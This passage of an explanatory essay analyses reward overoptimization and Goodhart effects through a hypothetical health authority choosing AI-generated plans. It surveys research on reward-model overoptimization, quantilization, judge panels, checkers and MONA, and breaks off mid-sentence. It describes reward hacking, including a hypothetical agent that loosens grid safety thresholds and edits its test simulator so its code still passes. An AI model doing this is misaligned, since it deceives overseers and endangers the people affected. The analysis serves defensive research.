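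Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas from the ideation study that researchers had since carried out. Each of 33 pairs set a new idea against the existing method it was meant to beat, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6 percent). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that scoring new ideas in advance works.

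They did run a clean test of one feature by adding the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI, to the descriptions of the losing ideas. The names couldn't affect the ideas' results, so any drop in accuracy would have meant that the system was rewarding prestige, but accuracy held up.

For other features, the researchers could only compare different pairs of ideas. A language model suggested 289 features that the system might favour, such as mathematical complexity. On average, the system was right on 81.3 percent of pairs where the better idea had more of the feature and on 68.5 percent where it had less. The system therefore tended to favour these features, but some of them may help ideas succeed.

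Evaluators that read only the text can still prefer ideas that nobody has tested. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs, each containing an idea as researchers had carried it out and an untested rewrite of it. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and giving it access to related papers did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites might have worked better, so the ten choices may not all be mistakes.

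### What past results add

Predictions improve greatly when the evaluator has the results of similar experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models, which took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. A language model, Claude Opus 5, read a description of each proposed change and predicted how much it would improve performance. Across five research settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with results from the same setting.

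Seeing past results also led to better choices. In one setting, where the goal was to train a model to write better code, Wang and colleagues had the predictor select three experiments out of sixteen. When three were chosen at random, the best of them fell on average 4.2 percentage points short of the best of the sixteen. The shortfall was 2.2 points when Claude Opus 5 chose without past results and 0.8 points when it could see 34 of them.

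A simpler predictor, which estimated each gain from the most similar past experiments, made a mistake in one unfamiliar setting. It predicted that a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the new setting already used Muon, and the change made performance worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the drop almost exactly, even without past results. Nobody had selected this experiment for its high predicted gain, so the mistake was not an extremal Goodhart effect.

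These results come from light selection among experiments that nobody had written to score well with the predictor. Training a generator on the predictions would be a much harder test. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system this way. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) suggests the same for its small trained models, which match or beat leading models at picking the better of two ideas. That paper acknowledges that it has not yet shown how useful its models would be even for drawing up a shortlist.

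### Carrying out ideas by the hundred

In some fields, software can now carry out the ideas, so they don't need to be scored in advance. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the code for each idea, runs the experiment and returns the result. In one task, language models had to improve a method for training a small model to solve math problems. The existing method reached 48.0 percent accuracy. The best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4 percent, and a search through 500 ideas, in which later ideas built on earlier results, reached 69.4 percent.

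Most of the ideas did not improve results. In the search by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, among the ideas that ran, those that only adjusted existing settings averaged 48.4 percent and those that changed the algorithm averaged 45.0 percent. Picking one of these ideas at random would bring no gain on average, so the benefit came from testing hundreds and keeping the best.

Even an experimental result can overstate how good an idea is. Si and colleagues recorded each idea's highest accuracy at any point in training, always on the same test problems, and reported the best of the 500 ideas. Some of the winner's lead is therefore probably luck. This matters because they compare it with the best student in a Stanford class, who reached 68.8 percent on the same task, only 0.6 points less. Rerunning both methods on new problems would be equivalent to rescoring. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether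 the best ideas work on larger models or other data.

Another task was to train a small language model to predict text more accurately. During early development, several ideas changed the model so that information about the words it had to predict leaked into its input. This raised the measured accuracy without making the model better at prediction. Si and colleagues then locked the evaluation settings and made the model predict one word fragment at a time, which stopped the leak.

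## Which effect dominates as optimization pressure grows

In one experiment, searching through 500 research ideas gave a better result than sampling 50, but software ran every idea and measured how well it worked. An evaluator that only reads plans makes mistakes, and each extra plan is another chance for a misjudged one to win. Whether more plans still help depends on how many the health authority collects, how common the misjudged ones are, and how much harm they do.

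### Three measures of pressure

The simplest measure of optimization pressure is n, the number of plans the authority chooses from. It applies only to methods that choose among finished plans, and it overstates the pressure if the generator keeps writing nearly the same plan. KL divergence applies to any method, including training. For best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n, so going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises it from 3.6 nats to 8.2. The third measure is how far the chosen plans outscore the generator's average plan.

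For best-of-n with normally distributed scores, these measures convert into one another. The winner scores roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence is close to log n − 1. The winner's score therefore rises roughly in proportion to d = √KL, which is why several of the studies below plot their results against d.

Comparisons between methods are much less reliable. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same improvement or the same deterioration. Training changes some things that don't affect quality. For example, if a generator starts numbering its paragraphs, its KL divergence from the original rises even if the score and the outcome value stay the same.

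A small change to the generator can also do a lot of damage if it favours outputs that the evaluator overrates, as the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors showed. Wahi gives an example in which a larger change is safer than a smaller one. A generator produces three outputs equally often. All are worthless, but the evaluator gives the second a score of 1 and the other two 0, so the average error is 0.33. Shifting the generator towards the first output takes 0.280 nats and lowers the average error to 0.15, while a shift of only 0.013 nats towards the second raises it to 0.40.

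KL divergence limits how much the average error can change. If the error always lies within a range of width w, its average cannot move by more than w√(KL/2). When scores and values are both between 0 and 1, the error can range from −1 to 1, so w can be as large as 2. Picking the higher-scoring of two plans, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, could then raise the average error by up to 0.62. That limit is too loose to reassure the authority much.

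Gao and colleagues found that their two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal scores instead of equal KL, though reinforcement learning at first needed a higher score for the same true improvement and later reached a higher peak. But scores from different evaluators have different scales, and a score with a ceiling stops measuring pressure once most of the chosen plans have full marks. KL divergence works well for tracking one method as pressure increases, while the score is better for comparing two methods that use the same evaluator.

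### Curves measured with a stand-in for the truth

Much of what researchers know about the shape of overoptimization comes from Gao and colleagues. Measuring it with human judges would have required a very large number of labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for pairs of answers to written instructions, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy.

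The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the average gain in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement tails off. The gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, where the derivative α − 2βd is zero. It disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at a hundred samples, best-of-n would need about five million to lose the whole gain. For reinforcement learning the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

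Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it after seeing all the results.

Gao and colleagues also related the two coefficients to the four Goodhart effects. If noise is the only problem and everything is normally distributed, the true gain is a fixed fraction of the gain in score. The proxy's score rose roughly in line with d, so under these assumptions the true gain would too, but less steeply. They therefore interpreted the gap between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart. Noise of this kind can't make the true gain fall, so they attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the generator moved towards answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. They didn't assign separate coefficients to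 causal or adversarial effects.

This interpretation is plausible, but the curve alone does not establish it. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall, as it did in the earlier example of rare misread plans. A straight line also fit the proxy's scores poorly, so the gap between the slopes is only a rough measure of noise.

The results for different proxy sizes support this interpretation of β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, as one would expect if they scored unfamiliar answers more accurately. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the same α fitted proxies of every size, so the only advantage of a larger proxy was that the improvement lasted longer.

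The interpretation also makes a prediction. Suppose developers split training into k rounds and retrain the proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain rises by

βd log k

Fresh comparisons would then reduce the extremal loss but not the regressional loss. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

Their smooth curves are averages over many questions, and single questions look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100, it gave the top score to an answer about a tornado that the gold model rated far lower. Among 30,000, it gave the top score to an answer about a pothole that the gold model rated above the sponge. An authority with one decision to make would see jumps like these instead of a smooth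 rise and fall. The gold model's rating of the pothole answer also shows that it was a flawed evaluator, so the measured curves leave out any error it shared with the proxies.

A similar rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained directly on people's preferences to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the quality of the summaries. Models with more freedom to move away from the original model did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

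The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. A good fit to either formula is therefore weak evidence about what causes the decline.

The two studies seem to disagree about how the generator's size affects overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, started to overoptimize almost immediately, while larger ones took longer to do so. The likely reason is that in direct training the same network is both the generator and, implicitly, the evaluator, so a smaller generator is also a worse evaluator.

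The health authority's evaluator is more likely to be a language model with a rubric. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examined similar judges in 16 combinations of generator size, judge size and reasoning mode. The best quality reached was higher with a larger generator and with a larger judge. According to the paper, this should not be treated as a universal law, partly because the judge that gave the scores also picked which versions to compare. The paper also excludes its earlier KL curves as evidence because the processing behind the KL values can no longer be fully reconstructed.

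All these measurements come from answers to chat prompts or from short summaries, not from plans that an organization might carry out over a year, and nobody acted on the answers. The general pattern may well carry over to plans, but the authority can't use these curves to determine how many samples are safe.

### How much selection the evidence can support

An evaluator that has learned from few examples has little basis for choosing among thousands of plans. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, turned this into a formula. The evaluator learns from M comparisons, each recording which of two plans is better. The plans' values are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, and any given plan has a probability p of being relevant to the current request. If the selection uses at most K nats, the average gain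 over a typical plan is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms are separate limits. Even a perfect evaluator can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations from K nats of selection. The other limit comes from the evidence. M comparisons involve at most 2M plans, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the evaluator has no information about any others. It can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM plans, and the gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

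Suppose the authority has 300 comparisons between past reforms and a tenth of the reforms are relevant to emergency waits. The evidence then supports a gain of at most 2.9 standard deviations. Selecting from more than about 165 plans (4.1 nats of selection) cannot raise that limit. With 30,000 comparisons, the limit would be 4.2 standard deviations, reached at about 16,000 plans. If only one reform in a hundred were relevant, 300 comparisons would support a gain of at most 2.0 standard deviations, reached at 18 plans. Making ten times as many of the reforms relevant would raise the limit by the same amount as collecting ten times as many comparisons.

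Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of chat answers, then picked the best of up to 8,192 new answers to each of 128 prompts. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A formula with √M instead had an R² of only 0.803.

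This is good evidence that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A plain log M reached 0.990 for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. With larger proxies, √(log M) had a clearer lead. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to find each proxy's peak, which an authority that doesn't know its plans' outcome values could not do.

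Their results were almost the same when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights the same sampled answers by their scores. This is compatible with the large difference Gao and colleagues found between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because reweighting adds KL divergence only by favoring higher-scoring answers, whereas real training also adds it through other changes to the model.

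The numerical limits in the hospital example shouldn't be taken literally, because the model assumes that plans' values are independent. Its evaluator therefore can't learn about a new plan from similar old ones, whereas a physician who has seen three hospitals add evening nurses knows something about how a fourth would fare. The proof also assumes that the evaluator rates every unknown plan as average, so selecting too hard wastes effort but does no harm. The outcome value falls only if the evaluator overrates unfamiliar plans.

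Much more is at stake with the highly capable agents described earlier. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information such an agent's fixed objective must contain for the result to be acceptable:

bits ≥ D/a

Here a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D measures how far the required performance is above what an agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective. For example, if the required performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields at most 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

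The requirement is so large because the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns what is possible. Any single good outcome the designer names will almost certainly be out of reach, so the objective has to rank enough outcomes correctly that at least one good one is attainable.

This proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that this hardly lowers the requirement if all outcomes in a group are about equally attainable. That seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could probably bring about some version of "patients are seen promptly and the staff stay", even if it could not bring about any particular version. If *a* were close to 1, the bound would shrink to a few bits.

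Under a mild condition, a limited agent can still do some good, however little information the designer can supply. This result fits the measured rise and fall, but the authority can't determine the right level of pressure from it.

### Noise and a rare flaw in the same evaluator

To see how two effects combine, suppose ordinary plans have values and scoring errors that are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One plan in 10,000, perhaps one that caps every emergency visit at forty minutes, exploits a flaw in the evaluator. It scores 8, which an ordinary plan almost never does, but its value is −5.

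A flawed plan wins whenever the authority draws at least one, so its chance of winning is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The winner's average value is the value of the best-scoring ordinary plan multiplied by the chance that no flawed plan appears, minus 5 times the chance that one does. The last two columns split the winner's average scoring error by cause.

| Plans scored | Chance that a flawed plan wins | Winner's score | Winner's value | Error from noise | Error from the flaw |
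|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.18 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.59 | 1.71 | 1.76 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 3.0% | 4.19 | 1.83 | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.91 | 1.60 | 2.07 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.06 | −2.16 | 1.00 | 8.22 |

The value peaks at a little over 300 plans. Beyond about 4,000, the authority would do better to pick a plan at random. The score keeps rising throughout, so the authority can't detect the problem from it. Checking a random sample would not help either, because the flaw lowers the correlation between score and value only from 0.71 to 0.70. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs. The highest-scoring output is the worst and makes up 2 percent of what the generator writes, yet score and quality are positively correlated overall.

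Which effect dominates depends on what the authority wants to know. Up to about 1,700 plans, noise accounts for more of the average scoring error than the rare flaw does, so it is the main reason the winning plan falls short of its score. But beyond about 300 plans, the loss from the rare flaw exceeds the gain from further selection. The flaw therefore matters most to an authority deciding whether to ask for more plans, long before it becomes the main source of error.

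Reducing the noise hardly changes that decision. If the authority halves the standard deviation of the ordinary errors, the peak value rises from 1.83 to about 2.36, but the best number of plans is still under 400. That number falls to about 40 if the flaw is ten times as common, and to about 50 if the flawed plan is ten times as harmful, at −50. In Gao and colleagues' formula, noise mostly affects α, while the frequency and harm of flawed plans mostly affect β.

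The fall in this model is much steeper than in their experiments. Under their formula, best-of-n with a peak at 300 samples would need about 400 million samples to lose the whole gain. One likely reason is that they averaged over many questions, each with its own flaws, mostly mild and some rarer than others. This model has a single severe flaw, so the authority either avoids it or suffers its full effect.

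*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in code generation. A model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests, but some faulty programs also pass. Each further attempt is less likely to produce a correct program, while the risk of having accepted a faulty one grows. Even when computing cost nothing, the best limit was three attempts or fewer. If accepting a faulty program did ten times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit for almost every model was zero.

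*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore measures an evaluator's errors before deciding how far to rely on it. For the health authority, this would mean measuring how often its top-scoring plans are harmful and how much their scores vary between readings.

However, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that the effect of more sampling depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common at the very highest scores. If correct answers are, best-of-n can keep improving even when the scores have a heavy tail. In the hospital model, if a few excellent plans scored 12, best-of-n would eventually select one of them over the flawed plans that score 8, so a decline at a thousand plans could reverse at a million.

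### The order in which the effects take over

Regressional Goodhart dominates first and extremal Goodhart later if the noise is light-tailed, the flawed plans are rare, and the generator doesn't adapt to its evaluator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same order in training, where high scores go with real quality until the generator produces kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Goel and colleagues' graders, which began to disagree near step 120, also fit this description.

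The order changes if the flawed plans are common. Wahi calculates both cases for a generator with five possible outputs, whose average value is 0.31. In the first case, the evaluator overrates two outputs that together make up 4 percent of what the generator writes. With best-of-n, the average value rises to 0.68 at eight samples, then falls towards 0.10. In the second case, the evaluator gives its top score to a worthless output that the generator writes half the time. The average value drops to 0.18 with two samples and never recovers. Testing the evaluator only on ordinary plans would be more likely to reveal the second flaw than the first, because the affected output is so common.

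Causal Goodhart has no fixed place in the order. However many plans are scored, it can occur only if the recorded wait can fall without patients being seen sooner. When that is possible, the effect may appear among the first few plans, because putting a greeter at the door is a much more obvious idea than a forty-minute cap. In the earlier example of plans that only changed the timing, the real improvement had already halved at a hundred plans.

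A more capable planner can also find more ways to change an indicator. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is penalized for outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces recorded outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. It also changes the simulator that tests its code so the code still passes. An agent that could barely get a code change accepted would not endanger the grid, however many changes it proposed.

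Adversarial Goodhart depends even less on n. Suppose the generator exploits the flaw in the hospital model in one plan out of ten. A set of ten plans then contains at least one such plan 65 percent of the time, and the winner is worth −2.88 on average, compared with 1.08 for the original generator. In the model, even choosing the higher-scoring of two plans gives a worse result than taking the first one whenever more than about 7 percent of plans use the flaw.

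Gao and colleagues left this effect out of their curves because they considered their 2022 models too weak to produce it. But a generator can become this dangerous without reasoning about its evaluator. At the growth rate in the earlier training example, about 17 rounds would raise the share of flawed plans from one in 10,000 to one in ten. An authority that had correctly chosen to score 300 plans from the original generator would then pick a flawed plan practically every time.

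## Ways to choose a plan when the score is flawed

An authority that can't repair its evaluator can still change how it uses the scores. Shrinking scores towards the average corrects the predicted values for noise, but a plan whose score is far too high usually stays at the top. Most examples here use the earlier model, in which the values and scoring errors of ordinary plans both have a standard deviation of 1, and one plan in 10,000 scores 8 but is worth −5.

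### Drawing lots among the top plans

In *Quantilizers* (2016), MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization*, which means choosing at random among the top-scoring few percent of plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. With q = 0.01, the authority could score 10,000 of the generator's plans and pick one at random from the top 1 percent, which is 100 plans.

This makes each plan in the top 1 percent a hundred times as likely as it was when the generator wrote it, and rules out all the others. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any kind of harm that the score overlooks, therefore,

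average harm of the chosen plan ≤ (average harm of the generator's plans) / q

This holds even if the authority doesn't know which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher average score.

In the hospital model, a set of 10,000 plans contains one flawed plan on average, and it will be among the hundred highest-scoring. Choosing at random from that hundred picks a flawed plan 1 percent of the time, and the chosen plan is worth 1.82 on average. Choosing the highest-scoring plan picks a flawed one 63 percent of the time, and the chosen plan is worth −2.16 on average.

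Quantilization has a smaller advantage over simply collecting fewer plans. Best-of-n makes no plan more than n times as likely, so best-of-100 has the same limit on harm as quantilization with q = 0.01. Best-of-100 chooses a plan worth 1.71. Quantilization adds about 0.1 to that, but the authority has to score 10,000 plans instead of 100. Even with the best possible q, about 0.35 percent, quantilization chooses a plan worth 1.93, compared with 1.83 for best-of-300.

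The guarantee also depends on the quality of the generator's plans. If training has led it to exploit the flaw in one plan out of ten, the top 1 percent consists entirely of such plans. In the earlier example, one plan in a hundred only changes how hospitals time the wait. Those plans fill the top 1 percent, so quantilization with q = 0.01 always picks one and the real wait does not fall. With q = 0.1, it picks one a tenth of the time, and the real wait falls by about 17 minutes on average. To choose q well, the authority needs a rough idea of how common such plans are.

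MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the authority picks a new plan each month from the top 10 percent, a particular sequence of twelve plans can become 10¹² times as likely as it would be without this selection. The limit on harm is then useless against damage caused by the plans in combination, such as a year of small staff cuts.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that quantilization's guarantee for a plan's overall value holds however much the score overrates plans, provided it can underrate them only by a limited amount. The guarantee can fail when the generator's plans are acceptable on average only because a few low-scoring ones are unexpectedly excellent, since quantilization discards those and may keep the harmful ones. If hidden effects can be very large in both directions, the only method with any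 guarantee is to pick one of the generator's plans at random.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations in place of a generator's plans. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained on that score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which were networks that imitated only the highest-scoring demonstrations, outperformed the trained agents on all three tasks. Compared with networks that imitated every demonstration, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1 percent did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a driving task and on video pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the networks could only approximate a true quantilizer, but they suggest that the theorem is a poor guide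 to when the method will help in practice.

### Tuning how hard to select

The authority could also weaken best-of-n gradually. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied *soft best-of-n*, which draws n plans and picks each one with a probability proportional to

exp(λ · score)

At λ = 0 every plan has the same chance. As λ grows, the method turns into ordinary best-of-n.

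Soft best-of-n depends heavily on the scale of the scores. Suppose one of a hundred plans is flawed and has a score of 8. With λ = 1, soft best-of-n picks it more than 90 percent of the time, because exp(8) is larger than all the other weights combined. Khalaf and colleagues assume scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the authority can arrange by replacing each score with its percentile. The flawed plan then scores only slightly above the next one, and even with λ = 10 its chance of being picked is about 10 percent.

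Their algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses n or λ using a set of examples that have both a score and a true value. Let v(u) be the average value of plans at percentile u. The average value of the best-of-n winner is the integral of v(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹, and HedgeTune looks for the n at which its derivative is zero:

∫₀¹ v(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

For soft best-of-n, it looks for the λ at which value and percentile are no longer correlated among the selected plans. Bakshi and Bose derived the same kind of condition for robot planners.

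To test this, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the score misleading only at the top, where higher scores meant lower true values. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave a true value 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true values. When the true value under best-of-n rose and then fell, tuning λ kept it at its peak. The best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score, when the small model's scores conflicted with the larger one's throughout.

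Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that the true value has at most one turning point as selection gets harder, so a search for the peak can't stop at the wrong one. They state it for any bounded true value, but it seems to need a further assumption about how value varies with score. In the earlier variant of the hospital model, where a few excellent plans score 12, the winner's value has two turning points because it rises, falls and rises again.

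The larger obstacle for the authority is the calibration set. HedgeTune needs true values, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking from a stronger but more expensive evaluator, so the result is only as reliable as that evaluator. The set must also include the rare flawed plans that cause the problem. If one plan in 10,000 has such a flaw and the authority calibrates on 300 plans, there is a 97 percent chance that the set contains none of them. In that case, HedgeTune would recommend selecting much too hard.

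### Juries and second opinions

A *jury* is a group of evaluators whose scores the authority combines, usually by averaging. Suppose each of m judges makes errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is

r + (1 − r)/m

With one judge, the highest-scoring of a hundred ordinary plans is worth 1.77 on average. Five judges with independent errors raise this to 2.29. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges raise it only to 1.98, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 2.05.

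Averaging works less well against a severe flaw, since one judge's enormous score can still raise the average. A *pessimistic ensemble* uses each plan's lowest score instead. If one judge gives the forty-minute cap an 8 and another gives it −5 because blood tests take an hour, the cap scores −5 and is ruled out. However, a good plan also loses if a single judge scores it low because it is unfamiliar.

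Shared errors weaken this protection. Suppose three judges each miss a certain kind of fault in 10 percent of the plans that have it. If their oversights are independent, all three miss it in only 0.1 percent of those plans. But if half of each judge's oversights have a shared cause, such as a rubric that doesn't mention the fault, all three miss it in about 5 percent, and selecting by score favours the plans they miss it in.

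Judges on a panel seem to share many errors, whether they are people or models. The majority vote of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts who read Goel and colleagues' research plans. The majority vote of five researchers did no better than chance at predicting which of two ideas would work. Wahi warns that repeated optimization against the same panel can expose its shared blind spots. Besides measuring how often the judges agree, he recommends testing whether exploits that fool one judge also fool the others, and checking the quality of the work itself.

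Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalPlan*, describe an unusually thorough set of precautions for judging AI-written plans. They trained language models to write plans for teaching programming to a particular learner, and they list six safeguards:

- The judges are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the example plans used in training. None of the judges supplied training rewards.
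- Each judge assesses one aspect of a plan at a time, in a separate request.
- When a judge compares two plans, it sees them in both orders, and inconsistent answers count as a tie.
- The judges compare each plan with a reference plan when they rate how satisfied a learner would be.
- Several measures use fixed rules and no language model.
- Before the main evaluation, two graduate students graded 100 plans, and the researchers accepted the judges only if they agreed well enough with the students and with each other.

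Keeping the judges out of training is probably the most valuable of these, because the generator had no chance to learn their preferences. Judging in both orders removes a known bias with little extra work. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reference plans, and the trained models had learned to imitate Sonnet's plans. A judge that rewards similarity to the reference could favour the trained models whether or not Sonnet's plans are good for learners.

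Two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also planners in the comparison, and they were the only planners that the panel preferred to the larger trained model. Wen and colleagues suggest that the panel may have responded to the quality of the dialogue. The two judges may also have favoured their own plans, although GPT-4o played the tutors for every planner in the sessions they read, which should have made their own plans harder to recognise. Leaving each judge out of comparisons that involve its own plans would be an easy check.

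A held-out evaluator avoids some of these problems if the authority doesn't use it to select the plan. Wahi distinguishes it from held-out inputs. Scoring plans for a new hospital with the old judge would show whether the generator had memorised particular cases, but only a different judge could show whether it had learned to produce plans that the old judge overrates.

### Checkers that pass or fail a plan

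Instead of ranking plans, an evaluator can accept or reject each one. Let b be the share of the generator's plans that are good. The checker accepts a fraction t of the good plans (the true-positive rate) and a fraction f of the bad ones (the false-positive rate). Out of all plans, it accepts bt that are good and (1 − b)f that are bad, so the share of accepted plans that are good is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

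If 10 percent of plans are good, and the checker accepts 90 percent of good plans and 10 percent of bad ones, the share of accepted plans that are good is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or one half, even though the checker judges 90 percent of all plans correctly.

The number of plans does not appear in the formula. If the authority requests plans until one passes, each new plan has the same chance of being good and passing, regardless of earlier results. Requesting more plans only raises the chance that one passes, from 86 percent with ten plans to over 99 percent with thirty. In either case, the accepted plan is good only half the time.

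The authority should trust a plan less if it took many attempts to get one past the checker. Suppose half of its requests are easy and half are hard, and that 50 percent of the plans for easy requests are good, but only 2 percent of the plans for hard ones are. With the same checker, a plan that passes on the first attempt is good 76 percent of the time. A plan that passes after nine rejections is good only 17 percent of the time, because by then the request is almost certainly a hard one.

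A better checker raises the share of passing plans that are good. Under the formula, a pass multiplies the odds that a plan is good by t/f, which is 9 in this example. A pass from a second checker with independent errors would multiply the odds by 9 again, raising the share from 50 to 90 percent. Running the same checker again would add nothing if it repeated its mistakes.

Pass/fail checking has the advantage of limiting how much selection can favor any one plan, which choosing the highest score does not do. A checker that accepts 18 percent of plans, as this one does, makes no plan more than 5.6 times as likely to be chosen as it would be without checking, however many plans the authority requests. An accepted plan that exploits an enormous scoring error gains no advantage over other accepted plans. But a generator trained on the checker's verdicts can learn to write bad plans that pass,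 which raises f.

Early experiments on checking plans used Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. A program can determine with certainty whether a plan works, because the rules fully specify what each move does. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 such problems. It solved 40 on its own, 55 when it also checked and criticised its plans, and 88 when a program checked them.

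GPT-4 was a poor checker because it accepted almost every plan, including 54 of the 55 valid ones and 38 of the 45 invalid ones. As a result, 59 percent of the plans it accepted were valid, hardly more than the 55 percent of all the plans it checked.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) extended the comparison to arithmetic puzzles and graph colouring. Performance again improved greatly with a sound checker, and it often got worse when GPT-4 checked its own answers. Most of the benefit remained when the sound checker gave no detailed criticism and the model just tried again. Later in 2024, the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98 percent of ordinary Blocksworld problems, so GPT-4's error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The formula still applies to current models, with their own values of b, t and f.

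No complete set of rules exists for checking hospital plans. A program could verify that every shift has a nurse, that nobody works more hours than the law allows and that the budget adds up. It would reliably reject plans that break these rules, but a plan can obey them all and still leave patients waiting. Judged by the outcome the authority cares about, even a perfect rule checker has a false-positive rate equal to the share of bad plans that obey the rules, and most bad plans might obey them.

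Wen and colleagues' training rewards show how soon rules stop being enough to judge a plan. Their program checks that no step depends on itself through other steps, that every prerequisite exists and that the steps have suitable tools. A plan that software has to run must meet these requirements. To assess whether a plan suits the learner, the program counts how many keywords from the learner's profile appear in the text. The count is exact, but a plan could mention "Android" in every step without adapting anything to an Android developer.

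They also ran the plans with a language model as the learner and measured how often the learner's final code solved the problem. The smaller of their two trained models produced plans that needed no format repairs and outscored every untrained planner on personalization and choice of tools. Yet its learners solved the problem only 77 percent of the time, the lowest rate among the nine planners. The larger trained model reached 92 percent, tied for the highest, so training on these rules does not necessarily hurt results. But plans can pass every check and look well adapted without teaching well.

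### Approving one step at a time

Some exploits take several steps. Suppose an AI system manages the authority's emergency departments and receives a reward every month. In March it changes when the waiting-time clock starts, and in June the recorded wait falls. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the March decision for the June figures, so the system learns to repeat it, even though anyone who looked at that decision would have seen little point in it.

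Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that withholds this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The reward for each step is

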